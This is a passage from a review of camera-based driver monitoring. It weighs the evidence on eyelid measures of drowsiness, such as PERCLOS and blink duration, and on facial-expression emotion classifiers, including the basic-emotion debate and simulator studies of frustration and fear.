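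*On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance Journeys* (Salvati, d'Amore and colleagues, 2021) uses the term PERCLOS even more loosely. It divides each minute into six ten-second segments and marks a segment as drowsy if the driver's eyelids were partly closed, or if the driver blinked or yawned. PERCLOS is then the share of segments marked drowsy, so a single yawn would give a PERCLOS of one-sixth even if the driver's eyes stayed open for the whole minute.

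The length of the window matters as much as the threshold. If all four slow closures came in the second half of the example minute, then, excluding blinks, a 30-second window would give 0 percent for the first half and 15 percent for the second. If the driver had made no slow closures in the previous 19 minutes, a 20-minute window would give 0.4 percent. A short window reacts quickly but can trigger an alarm after one long blink, while a long window can average a real emergency down to a percentage too low to trigger one.

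### Blink duration and eyelid speed

PERCLOS adds up the time the eyes are closed, regardless of how long each closure lasts. Twelve quarter-second closures and one three-second closure both total 5 percent of a minute, but the three-second closure is far more dangerous. Many researchers therefore also measure the length of each closure.

Dziuda and colleagues calculated the average length of eye closures longer than 200 milliseconds. They point out that this measure and PERCLOS fail in different ways. If the software counts blinks, a person who blinks a lot can have a high PERCLOS while wide awake, but her average closure will still be short. A misread frame hardly changes PERCLOS but can badly distort the duration. If the software mistakes one frame in the middle of a 1.2-second closure for an open eye, it records two closures of about 0.6 seconds.

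Neither PERCLOS nor blink duration was consistently better in studies that compared them. In the reaction-time tests in Abe's review, PERCLOS or a close variant did better in some and blink duration did better in others. In two driving-simulator studies, blink duration was more strongly linked with crashes, but in one of them PERCLOS was the better indicator of line crossings.

The amplitude-velocity ratio measures eyelid speed. Large blinks are naturally faster than small ones, so speed alone says little. Dividing the distance the lid travels by its top speed corrects for this:

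amplitude-velocity ratio = distance moved by the lid / peak speed of the lid

An alert driver's eyelid might fall 10 mm with a peak speed of 250 mm a second, so the ratio of distance to peak speed is 0.04 seconds. When she is drowsy, it might fall 8 mm with a peak speed of 100 mm a second, which gives a ratio of 0.08 seconds. Like the eye aspect ratio, this ratio doesn't change with the camera's distance from the face. Its measured value does vary with the frame rate, because the lid falls in roughly a tenth of a second and a slow camera can easily miss the peak speed.

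Most of the evidence on this ratio comes from special glasses, not dashboard cameras. The Australian Optalert system shines infrared light at the eyelid from the glasses' frame and combines several eyelid measures into one score, the Johns Drowsiness Scale. In one experiment in Abe's review, ten young adults stayed awake for 40 hours and responded to sounds. A version of the amplitude-velocity ratio identified the worst periods better than the other eye measures, including the combined score. Abe considers the combined score better validated on a single device than PERCLOS, because PERCLOS studies have used many different instruments.

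### Yawning and nodding

Yawning is the most familiar sign of tiredness, but researchers have tested it much less thoroughly than eye closure. People also yawn when they are bored, have just woken up or see someone else yawn. A yawn alone is therefore weak evidence of drowsiness, and software usually counts yawns alongside eyelid measures.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Fatigue Driving Detection Method Based on Combination of BP Neural Network*, trained a small neural network on three inputs: the number of yawns, the longest continuous eye closure and PERCLOS. Facial expressions caused false detections, so the researchers made the estimate build up across successive video segments, reasoning that fatigue accumulates but a laugh soon passes. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percent on recordings without marked expressions and by 8.4 percent on recordings with them. However, this method responds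 more slowly when a driver becomes drowsy quickly.

Nodding happens when the neck muscles lose tension. The head sinks forward, and the driver often wakes with a jerk and lifts it again. Software can look for this pattern in the head's pitch angle and check the eyelids to tell a nod from a glance at a phone. But a nod may come well after sleep begins. Wierwille and Ellsworth cite research in which people slept for several minutes before their muscle tone changed significantly, although other recordings, taken from the chin, showed muscle activity falling gradually as sleep approached. Software can therefore treat a dropped head as good evidence of sleep, but it can't rely on an upright head to show that the driver is alert.

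Movement also tends to increase as drivers become drowsy, then decrease as they become very drowsy. Wierwille and Ellsworth describe drivers who at first fight drowsiness by rubbing their eyes, scratching, pulling faces and shifting in the seat. Later, the face goes slack and they hardly move, except for an occasional large correction of the steering or of a leaning head. Because an alert driver and a very drowsy one may both sit still, software that always treats more movement as more drowsiness, or always as less, will be wrong at one end of the range. Changes in posture may give an earlier sign than nodding.

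### Testing PERCLOS in the laboratory

The simulator experiments by Wierwille's group established PERCLOS mainly as a standard for judging other measures. In the main experiment, twelve people aged 18 to 40 who had been up since about seven in the morning drove a moving simulator from half past midnight until three. An experimenter watched each driver's eyes on a monitor and tracked the eyelids by hand with a sliding control. The researchers aimed to predict drowsiness, defined by PERCLOS and in four other ways, from steering, lane position and similar signals that a car could record.

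Estimates from one typical formula correlated at 0.87 with the drowsiness measure, and the formula correctly classified 79 percent of the periods as alert, questionable or drowsy. Average accuracy hardly fell when the group tried formulas of this kind on twelve new drivers. This was good evidence that closing eyes and poor driving go together in sleepy people. However, the evidence was somewhat biased, because the researchers had replaced one volunteer who showed no signs of drowsiness, suspecting a secret nap or a stimulant. A camera might misjudge such people.

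Wierwille and Ellsworth summarise an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that compared eyelid measures with lane keeping. Time spent out of the lane correlated at 0.62 with PERCLOS and at 0.47 with average eyelid closure, so it was more closely related to long, nearly complete closures than to general droopiness. Closed eyes are also a direct cause of bad steering.

*Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue* (Dinges, Mallis and colleagues, 1998) describes a stricter comparison, carried out for the US road safety agency. Fourteen healthy men stayed awake for 42 hours. Every two hours they took a 20-minute psychomotor vigilance test, pressing a button as fast as possible whenever a light appeared, at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. The number of lapses, defined as responses slower than half a second, rose about tenfold over the experiment.

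Meanwhile, six technologies recorded the men's eyes, heads and brain activity. The technologies' suppliers had to score the recordings without knowing the time of day or how many lapses had occurred. The researchers then calculated how well the scores matched changes in each man's lapses over the 20 test sessions.

| Measure | Men with usable data | Average correlation | Range between men |
|---|---|---|---|
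| PERCLOS, 80 percent threshold | 10 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Brain-wave program, first supplier | 4 | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.66 |
| Brain-wave program, second supplier | 4 | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.95 |
| Head-position sensor, better of two scores | 5 | 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| Blink monitor built into glasses | 14 | 0.33 | −0.49 to 0.91 |
| Blink counter beside the eye | 6 | 0.57 | 0.20 to 0.85 |

PERCLOS also tracked the men's lapses better than their own sleepiness ratings, which correlated with lapses at 0.63. It did well even in the first 22 hours, before the most extreme sleep loss. A 70 percent closure threshold worked as well as an 80 percent one. This is consistent with the worked example above, because a looser threshold can raise every score without changing how closely the scores rise and fall with lapses. The choice of threshold matters when a car compares the score with a fixed warning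 limit.

The correlation for lapses fell from 0.87 to 0.63 when Dinges and colleagues compared single minutes instead of whole 20-minute sessions. They concluded that a monitor would need to average over more than a minute, and probably over as much as 20 minutes, in which time a car on a motorway travels more than 35 kilometres.

People scored the videos by hand, so the experiment tested the measure and not an automatic camera. Four of the recordings were unusable because of glare from lenses that some of the men wore for another device. The researchers acknowledged that the test favoured PERCLOS, because nobody can respond quickly to a light with their eyes shut. Later experiments with sounds weaken that objection, but they don't show that pressing buttons for 20 minutes is equivalent to driving.

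### From the simulator to the road

Dziuda and colleagues tested an automatic camera on eight professional truck drivers in a simulator with a real Mercedes cab. Each man drove the same 40 to 48 minute route twice, once rested and once after a night shift. The software counted each time the eyes were at least about 75 percent closed for more than 200 milliseconds, and the researchers could correct its mistakes by hand.

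During the rested drive, average PERCLOS rose from 3.6 percent in the first five minutes to 7.2 percent in the last five. After the night shift, it rose from 8.2 to 15.1 percent. These averages fit the theory well, but two men account for much of the result. One finished the drowsy drive at 28 percent and the other at 42 percent, so the remaining six must have averaged about 8.5 percent. That is not far above the rested figure for the whole group and well below either of the usual limits. The researchers concluded that they couldn't set a single warning threshold from these data.

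Larger sets of evidence also show a clear average effect with many exceptions. Abe lists 16 comparisons in driving simulators, and in 14 of them PERCLOS or a similar measure responded to what the researchers did to make people drowsy. The record is weaker on real roads and test tracks.

| Drivers | Comparison | Change in eye closure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 nurses commuting | After a night shift and before it | Higher after the shift |
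| 16 night-shift workers on a track | After a night shift and after a night's sleep | None |
| 89 drivers on a motorway, with automated driving | Night and day | Higher at night |
| 16 people aged 21–33 on a track | After 29 hours awake and after 8 hours' sleep | Higher after sleep loss |
| 17 people aged 50–65 on the same track | After 29 hours awake and after 8 hours' sleep | None |
| 15 people with sleep apnoea and 15 without, in a week of normal driving | The two groups | None |

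These studies are hard to combine because they used different devices, and the apnoea study compared patients with healthy people rather than the same people in two conditions. Even so, PERCLOS is less dependable in a moving car than in a laboratory where people watch a screen. Drivers turn their heads, wear glasses and pass through changing light. Traffic may also keep them more alert. In a simulator, automated driving increased eye closure even during the day, but researchers didn't see this effect in daytime driving on a real road.

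Whether eyelid measurements reveal sleep loss can depend on the device. In one experiment that Abe describes, 22 young adults took a reaction test and drove a simulator after a normal night and after a night without sleep. The glasses-based Optalert system recorded more time with the eyes closed after the sleepless night, while a camera called Copilot recorded no change in PERCLOS. The camera took only three samples a second and worked only within a limited range of gaze directions.

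For drivers, several other measures have also beaten PERCLOS in particular tests, including blink duration, a steering-based program, and a program that combined brain activity with eye movements. None has done so consistently. The relationship with crashes is also unsettled: Abe found three studies that reported a correlation between PERCLOS and simulator crashes and three that included a result without one. (One study is in both groups, presumably because its two devices disagreed.)

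### When the eyelids mislead

PERCLOS is weak at detecting moderate drowsiness. In one simulator experiment, 41 adults slept their normal hours or lost two or four hours of sleep, and PERCLOS didn't change. In another, PERCLOS was only loosely related to weaving in the lane when drivers were mildly or moderately tired. Abe found no on-road study of moderate sleep loss. This is a serious gap, since far more people drive after a short night's sleep than after 29 hours awake.

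The results for the older drivers on the test track are more worrying, because they drifted more in their lane after a night without sleep but their eye closure didn't increase. Abe suggests that sleepiness had made them inattentive without bringing them close to falling asleep. Older drivers do sometimes close their eyes more when sleepy, however. In a simulator study, 16 people with an average age of 53 closed their eyes more in the afternoon after a large lunch than they had in the morning.

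A person can also stop responding with their eyes open. Some people's eyelids don't close fully even in sleep, and a sleepy driver may stare ahead without taking anything in. In the 42-hour experiment, PERCLOS tracked one man's lapses less well than anyone else's. One of the brain-wave programs tracked them much better, with a correlation of 0.84, and counting blinks also worked well. He may have been lapsing with his eyes partly open, but the published correlations aren't enough to tell.

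Sahayadhas and colleagues argued that visible signs of drowsiness appear only once a driver has started to fall asleep, often too late to prevent a crash. This is a reasonable objection to a system that waits for a two-second eye closure, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 60 metres, but it applies less to a measure that rises over many minutes, as PERCLOS did in the truck drivers. In a two-week study of night-shift workers, blink duration and PERCLOS recorded before a drive were the best predictors of whether the driver's eyes would close for more than half a second during it.

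Eyelid measures can indicate sleep too early. In 30 patients with known or suspected sleep disorders who were trying to stay awake in a quiet room, PERCLOS detected whether sleep occurred better than the other eye measures did. But it placed the start of sleep earlier than brain recordings did, and the 95 percent interval for the timing was 21.1 minutes. A system may therefore correctly detect that a driver is in danger of falling asleep but be unable to predict when.

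### Can drivers judge their own sleepiness?

The KSS, the usual reference measure for drivers, relies on drivers to judge their own sleepiness, and sleepiness may impair that judgement. Wierwille and Ellsworth cite a 1973 survey of 1,500 people renewing their licences in North Carolina. Of those who had been drowsy at the wheel, 31 percent said they had become drowsy before they were aware of it. These reports relied on memory, but they suggest that a driver's rating can lag behind her actual sleepiness.

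Salvati and colleagues asked three professional drivers for a KSS rating every 15 minutes during 14 afternoon drives on a motorway circuit. The ratings often didn't match a camera-based drowsiness score, and the researchers concluded that drivers lack a clear idea of how sleepy they are. The evidence for that is weak because the score was the loose version of PERCLOS that includes blinks and yawns, so the mismatch could equally mean that the score was wrong.

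Averaged over a group, the ratings follow driving performance quite well. Sahayadhas and colleagues describe a study of 20 people in which the typical standard deviation of the car's sideways position was 0.19 metres at a KSS of 1, 0.26 at 5, 0.36 at 8 and 0.47 at 9. But some drivers never exceeded 0.25 metres, even when they rated themselves at 9. They may have been exaggerating their sleepiness, or they may have been struggling to stay awake while still steering well. Alerting them would count as correct if a warning system were tested against the KSS, but as a false alarm if it were tested against lane keeping.

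Self-reports can also detect fatigue better than the camera. Before the drive, the truck drivers' scores on a fatigue questionnaire averaged 9 when they were rested and 43 after a night shift, a much clearer separation than PERCLOS gave in the first five minutes of driving. But the drivers knew whether they had just worked all night, which could have influenced their answers. In the 42-hour experiment, the men's ratings were the poorer guide, at least to lapses in a reaction test. Self-ratings seem to reflect how a person feels over several minutes better than they predict the next failure to respond.

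KSS ratings are also too infrequent to label each frame of training video reliably. When a driver gives one rating every five minutes, that rating has to label 9,000 frames at 30 frames a second. Drowsiness comes and goes within that time, so many frames labelled 8 will show a driver with her eyes wide open.

Trained observers can rate a driver's drowsiness minute by minute. In an experiment by Wierwille and Ellsworth, six graduate students watched one-minute clips of drivers' faces and rated each on a scale from not drowsy to extremely drowsy. When students rated the same clip twice, their ratings correlated at 0.88 within a session and 0.81 after about a week. But some students were stricter than others. On a 100-point scale, one rated clips about 8 points above the group average and another about 7 below it, so averaging several observers is safer than relying on one. Consistent ratings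 can also still be wrong, because observers look at the eyelids, as the camera does, and both will miss a driver who is barely conscious with her eyes open.

Brain recordings avoid that shared limitation and remain the standard way to establish that someone is asleep, but they are less conclusive about the approach to sleep. Wierwille and Ellsworth cite one researcher who found no reliable change in background brain activity until the eyes closed, and another group that saw sharp changes as drivers passed from alertness to drowsiness. Closing the eyes increases alpha activity even in people who are wide awake. Researchers have had more success combining brain recordings with measures of eyelid closure, which together can locate microsleeps to within a second.

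Dinges and colleagues argued that a drowsiness monitor must be validated against something relevant to drowsy driving, rather than a biological signal that only sounds convincing. For a warning meant to prevent crashes, that favours using lapses, lane departures and slow braking as the measures. These have the opposite weakness to the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), because they can miss a sleepy driver who makes no mistakes for an hour on a straight, empty road, and can flag an alert one who drifts out of lane while reaching for a bottle of water.

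## Emotion from facial expression

Drowsiness makes the eyelids droop, which a camera can measure, but anger has no such dependable effect on the face. An angry driver may scowl, swear, go quiet or smile at the child in the back seat. Software that estimates emotion from a face therefore relies on an assumption about how expressions relate to feelings, which psychologists have debated for decades.

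### Building an emotion classifier

Most driver-emotion software is a neural network trained on labelled faces to map an image's pixels directly to one of a fixed list of emotions. *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue, Distraction*, by Zambrano, Arias and colleagues, describes a typical example. They started with MobileNetV2, a network small enough to run in real time, which had already learned general visual features from a large collection of everyday photographs. They changed its last layer to give seven outputs: neutral, happy, sad, disgusted, angry, afraid and surprised. Then they trained it on 15 passes through RAF-DB, a set of about 30,000 labelled faces. They randomly flipped the images or changed their brightness so that the network would cope with varied conditions.

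For each face, the last layer produces a score *z* for every emotion on the list. The software turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Training then compares these probabilities with the label, using a penalty called cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(*p* of the labelled emotion)

If the label is "sad" and the network gives "sad" a probability of 0.30, the penalty is 1.2. If the network gives "happy" nearly all the probability and "sad" only 0.05, the penalty is 3.0. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty. The penalty compares the network's output only with the label, so a label that is wrong about what the person felt trains the network to repeat the error.

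The classifier's probabilities for the seven emotion labels must add up to 1, even when none of the labels fits. If a driver is chewing or about to sneeze, the classifier still gives her the label of the training faces hers most resembles, sometimes with a high probability.

Other networks output valence and arousal instead of emotion names. Training minimises the squared distance between the network's point and the raters' point on the plane. If the raters put a face at (−0.6, 0.6) and the network puts it at (−0.4, 0.3), the error is 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13. Using a numeric scale lets the software represent mild irritation as a smaller number instead of choosing between "angry" and "neutral". But developers usually average the raters' answers, which can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a face a valence of −0.6 and half give it +0.2, the network learns −0.2, a value none of them chose.

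### Where the labels come from

Psychologists made the standard sets of emotional faces mostly by asking people to pose. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, report that four sources supplied the faces for two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020. For two of those sources, researchers told people which muscles to move without naming an emotion, such as wrinkling the nose and pulling down the lower lip for disgust. For the other two, researchers named an emotion and people posed it. The happy faces in one of the oldest sets are an exception, because the photographer took them during ordinary conversation. The posed expressions are strong and much alike, and they lack cues such as tears, blushing and, in sad faces, a lowered gaze.

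The RAF-DB dataset uses pictures from the web, and raters labelled the emotion in each one. The people and lighting vary much more than in studio pictures, but the raters saw only the picture, so they didn't know whether a woman with her mouth wide open was terrified, acting or enjoying a roller coaster. People also tend to post photographs with striking expressions, and few of those resemble a commuter watching the car in front.

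A third method is to label recordings by situation. For example, researchers put drivers in a simulated traffic jam and label the whole recording "frustrated". This gets closer to real feelings, but the label will be wrong for some drivers and for some of the time, as it is when every minute of night driving is labelled "drowsy".

Dawel and colleagues separate two questions that researchers often confuse: whether observers can tell what a person feels, and how observers respond to the look of a face. Studies of posed faces can address only the second, because there is no felt emotion to compare with the observers' answers. The same limit applies to a network trained on raters' labels. A score of 90 percent on posed images means that the network chose the raters' label nine times out of ten. That may be useful to a company testing advertisements, but a car designed to calm angry drivers has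 to detect whether the driver actually feels angry.

### Ekman's theory and its critics

Basic-emotion theory is the usual justification for treating facial expression and emotion as equivalent. It holds that a few emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger or rotten food. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) report that theorists agree on at least five (happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust), and researchers often add surprise. Each has its own typical expression. An angry person lowers the brows and tightens the eyelids and lips, while a frightened person raises the brows, widens the eyes and stretches the mouth.

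Paul Ekman, the theory's best-known advocate, accepted that people don't always show what they feel. He and his colleagues introduced the idea of display rules, the social norms that lead people to hide or exaggerate an expression. The theory requires only that people scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough otherwise, for a scowl to be good evidence of anger.

Ekman's early evidence included work with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with the West. He had them listen to short stories and show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. Thirty-four American students then watched videotapes of nine of the Fore and picked one of six emotion words for each expression. The students chose the intended word 73 percent of the time for happiness, 68 percent for sadness, 51 percent for anger, 46 percent for disgust, 27 percent for surprise and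 18 percent for fear. Guessing would give about 17 percent, so they did little better than chance on fear.

Engineers nevertheless treated the theory as settled. *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms* (2016), a review of driver-monitoring methods, states that basic emotions have corresponding facial expressions in all cultures and notes that most expression-recognition systems of the time were designed to detect six of them.

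In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) argue that an emotion can be inferred from an expression only if people make that expression in most cases of the emotion (reliability) and seldom make it otherwise (specificity). They conclude that scowls, smiles and frowns occur with the predicted emotions more often than by chance, but that no expression is reliable and specific enough to diagnose an emotion.

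The evidence on specificity is especially thin, because most studies don't report how often an expression appears when the emotion is absent. Many psychologists regard the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness, but people can produce it on purpose when they aren't happy. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight showed this smile, and all eight were interacting with other people. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners showed it. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter felt, which matters for cars because a driver alone has no audience.

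Barrett and colleagues also compared posed and spontaneous expressions. The faces that people in several countries posed for anger, fear and surprise matched the predicted expressions fairly well, but the faces of people who actually felt an emotion matched much less closely. The researchers suggest that posed faces may reflect shared beliefs about emotion more than actual behaviour. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* describes an analysis in which even actors expressed the same emotion with many different faces.

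The critics acknowledge that every study relies on someone's judgement that the emotion was present, which weakens their case. If a disgusting film leaves half the viewers unmoved, their blank faces count against the theory even though they felt no disgust. The link between feeling and facial expression may therefore appear weak partly because studies measure the feeling poorly.

### How often the predicted expression appears

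In 2018 a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants found that people showed the predicted expression in about 19 percent of emotional episodes on average. In a later, more detailed set of analyses, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the full predicted expression appeared in an average of 13 percent of episodes, or 23 percent when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of its predicted expression averaged 0.30. The link was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions.

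Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They pointed out that the association is about 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also objected to some of the exclusions, such as leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness. Including those studies would have strengthened the link.

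The two sides apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is substantial for a theory of why people have facial expressions, but weak for judging one driver at one moment, since the expression accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in the feeling. Even if a fuller set of studies raised the correlation to 0.45, the expression would account for about 20 percent.

Other defenders of the theory looked for evidence outside the laboratory. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to find 16 kinds of expression in videos and compared them with the settings in which they occurred, such as weddings and sporting competitions. The collection contained six million public videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021).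 Each expression was linked to particular settings, and 70 percent of that pattern was the same across 12 world regions.

The findings of Cowen and colleagues are good evidence that people in different regions use their faces in similar ways. But they measured the settings in which expressions appeared, not what people felt. Smiles may be more common at weddings everywhere without each smile being a sign of happiness. The network's labels also came from English-speaking people in India, who matched the 16 patterns with English emotion words, according to ZME Science.

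Basic emotion theory has also changed. In *Debate*, a written exchange with two critics, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they include voice, gaze, head movements and touch among the ways people signal emotion. *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says for the Twenty-First Century Study* (2019) argues that critics attack an outdated version of the theory and focus too narrowly on facial expressions of six emotions. That reply may well be fair to the psychologists, but it doesn't help engineers, because a driver-emotion classifier that chooses among six emotions and a neutral option is built on the outdated version.

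Newer work supports a middle position. *More than just smiling* (2026) found signs that several positive emotions have recognisable facial patterns in natural settings. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) reviews studies in which spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear were broadly similar across cultures but differed in strength and frequency. For instance, people in individualist countries furrowed their brows more often, and East Asian groups tended to tone down their expressions. A detector tuned to strong expressions would therefore miss more emotion in some groups than in others.

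Software recognizes emotion from spontaneous expressions moderately well. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports typical accuracy of 50 to 70 percent, compared with 15 to 65 percent for human observers. These figures come mostly from people who sat facing a camera while watching films, looking at pictures or recalling memories.

### A test on 27 drivers

Zambrano and colleagues tested their classifier on 27 licensed drivers from the Ecuadorian highlands, 17 men and 10 women aged 24 to 50. The drivers sat in front of an ordinary USB camera for short sessions in simulated or static driving conditions. The table gives the published accuracy for each emotion and the number of drivers it implies.

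| Emotion | Correct, out of 27 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 27 | 100% |
| Anger or disgust | 26 | 96.3% |
| Surprise | 25 | 92.6% |
| Sadness | 18 | 66.7% |
| Fear | 0 | 0% |

The high scores measure only sensitivity. Zambrano and colleagues don't report how often the classifier detected happiness or anger in faces that showed neither, and a classifier that labeled every face happy would also score 100 percent for happiness. The sample is also small, so even with 27 successes in 27 attempts, the true rate among similar people could be as low as 87 percent.

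The anger figure needs careful interpretation because it also covers disgust. Zambrano and colleagues merged the two emotions, explaining that drivers often showed them with similar facial features. The system would therefore produce the same result for a driver furious at a van that cut in and one disgusted by a bad smell.

The main uncertainty is whether the drivers felt these emotions. The paper describes no film, traffic event or other method of producing them, and reports no ratings of how the drivers felt. Other behaviours in the test were staged. Zambrano and colleagues call the yawns "artificially induced", and the drivers simulated distraction by deliberately looking left, right, up and down. The ethics statement also says that review was waived because the data collection was non-invasive, a description that would not fit well with deliberately frightening the 27 drivers. The drivers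 most likely made the expressions on request, in which case the scores measure how well the network recognises posed expressions.

That possibility changes what the zero for fear means. Zambrano and colleagues attribute it to RAF-DB, whose fear expressions are overly dramatic and don't match how frightened drivers look. This explanation makes sense if the drivers were really afraid. If they were pretending, the failure could have other causes. Pretended fear is hard to recognise, as the American students who watched the Fore recordings found. Happy faces also outnumber fearful ones many times over in RAF-DB, so a network can keep its average penalty low while almost never labelling a face as afraid. The network may also have classified some of the frightened faces as surprised, since both expressions have raised brows and wide eyes.

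In the peer-review record published with the paper, one of the two anonymous reviewers pointed out that RAF-DB's exaggerated fear differed from the subtle, often suppressed expressions likely in real driving. The reviewer suggested training the network on a set of driving expressions or adapting it to them, which the published paper leaves to future work. The reviewer also asked for the drivers' ages, sexes and backgrounds, and objected that the tests were short and static. Neither reviewer asked how the drivers had come to look happy, angry or afraid, and both were satisfied after one round of changes.

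### Frustrated drivers

A better test makes people feel an emotion and then checks that they felt it. In *Recognizing Frustration of Drivers From Face Video Recordings and Brain Activation Measurements*, Ihme, Unni and colleagues (2018) had 30 people with an average age of 26 act as delivery drivers in a simulator. They had six minutes to deliver each parcel and were promised a €2 bonus for each one that arrived on time. In three drives, red lights, roadworks, slow cars and a slow pedestrian held them up. In three others, they could drive at the speed limit almost all the way. Their frustration ratings averaged 6.3 after the obstructed drives and 4.4 after the clear ones, so the obstructions did increase frustration, although people felt some on the clear drives too.

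Software measured 18 action units ten times a second, and the researchers averaged the values over each second. They subtracted each driver's average for the first minute of the drive, to allow for differences in resting faces, and removed the tenth of the data in which the head was turned or tilted too far. A statistical model then classified each second as coming from an obstructed drive or a clear one. Its accuracy averaged 62.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy reached 78 percent for three of the drivers, but was slightly below 50 percent for two and only 41 percent for another.

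Even the 62 percent accuracy may overstate how well the method works. Ihme and colleagues trained and tested each model on separate stretches of driving by the same person, so accuracy would probably be lower for a new driver. On the other hand, they labelled every second of an obstructed drive "frustrated", including the seconds before anything had gone wrong. Better labels might raise the accuracy.

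Ihme and colleagues then had software sort the seconds into five common facial patterns. The names in the table are their interpretations.

| Pattern | Main movements | Obstructed drives | Clear drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | Chin raised, lips puckered and pressed, nose wrinkled | 27.3% | 10.9% |
| Neutral | None | 22.7% | 33.7% |
| Neutral to slight smile | Lip corners pulled up | 20.6% | 22.6% |
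| Frowning | Brows lowered, nose wrinkled, lips sucked in | 19.2% | 22.8% |
| Smiling | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up, nose wrinkled | 10.3% | 10.1% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Frustration appeared mainly around the mouth. *Frustration in the face of the driver* (Ihme, Dömeland and colleagues, 2018), an earlier simulator study by some of the same researchers, also found that frustrated drivers tightened their lips and pressed them together. The wrinkled nose is harder to explain, since psychologists usually associate it with disgust. Ihme and colleagues suspect that their software may have mistaken eyebrow movements for it.

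Suppose a car treated each second of the "frustrated" pattern as a sign of frustration. If half of all driving were as obstructed as in the experiment, 71 percent of those seconds would come from obstructed drives. If only a tenth were, the share would fall to 22 percent. The car would also detect no frustration for almost three-quarters of the time in obstructed drives, because drivers showed other patterns then.

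The table also shows roughly how expressive people are when they drive alone, since the simulator had a single racing seat and the drivers had no passenger to react to. Their faces showed little or no emotion for about 43 percent of the time in the obstructed drives and 56 percent in the clear ones, counting the two mostly neutral patterns together. There seem to be no comparable counts for people driving alone on real roads. A commuter on a familiar route, with no bonus to lose, may well show less emotion than these drivers did.

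In a second experiment, 12 men drove similar routes wearing a cap that measured blood flow in the brain with near-infrared light. A model using those measurements identified the frustrating drives with 78.1 percent accuracy, although people are unlikely to wear such a cap for everyday driving. The people and drives were different, so the comparison with 62 percent is only rough, but it suggests that some frustration doesn't appear on the face.

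### Fear over five seconds

The same German research centre also tried to produce real fear. In *Understanding the Multidimensional and Dynamic Nature of Facial Expressions* (Zhang, Ihme and colleagues, 2021), people sat alone in a simulator while the car drove itself. A text message appeared, and five seconds later an oncoming vehicle swerved into their path and caused a crash, with loud braking and collision noises. For comparison, the same people took another automated drive with pictures of nature and relaxing music. The analysis covered 37 of the 50 volunteers. The researchers excluded ten because of technical problems detecting their faces, even though an LED band kept the lighting constant.

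The crash frightened people only moderately. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated themselves 2.77 for "scared" and 2.94 for "surprised", compared with 1.00 and 1.36 after the relaxing drive. For the first 2.6 seconds, their faces moved mainly in the brows and upper eyelids. From about 2.5 to 4.6 seconds, their lips stretched and parted and their jaws dropped, on and off.

Zhang and colleagues expected this order from the psychologist Klaus Scherer's component process model, in which a person judges an event in a fixed sequence: whether it is new, whether it is pleasant, what it means for her goals, and whether she can cope with it. Each judgement can move different parts of the face. The raised brows go with novelty, and the dropped jaw goes with a lack of control. If the model is right, a driver may never show the complete fear expression of the posed photographs at any one moment, so a network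 that processes one image at a time will depend on a combination that rarely occurs.

The experiment compared fear with relaxation, so it can't show whether a camera could tell fear from surprise. The brow movements had already begun when the event occurred, perhaps because of the text message. The results are averages over 37 people, and the experiment didn't test how often software would be right about an individual.

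Zhang and colleagues point out that correctly recognizing a driver's emotion is not enough to choose the car's response. A driver may be frightened by her automated car's driving or by something she has just heard on the phone, and her face looks the same either way. Driving more gently would help only in the first case, so the car needs information about traffic as well as her face.

### Smiling, squinting, talking and singing

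In the simulator, people smiled about 10 percent of the time whether or not traffic was blocking them, so a smile is a poor sign of a driver's mood. A driver who is losing patience may smile at the absurdity of a fourth red light, and a classifier that treats every smile as happiness, as the one in Ecuador did, will label her as happy.

Squinting produces the opposite mistake, because a driver facing a low sun lowers the brows and tightens the eyelids, and both movements are part of the predicted expression of anger. The frowning pattern was slightly more common in the clear drives than in the obstructed ones, so a system that treated frowns as anger would have been wrong more often than right about which drives were frustrating.

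Laughing also narrows the eyes, and a system that measures eyelids may mistake this for drowsiness. Zambrano and colleagues proposed using the emotion label to prevent such false alarms, and they conclude that it reduced them. They don't report how many false alarms occurred with and without the label, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But if the software ignores narrowed eyes whenever it detects a smile, it may fail to warn a very tired driver who is smiling at a passenger's joke.

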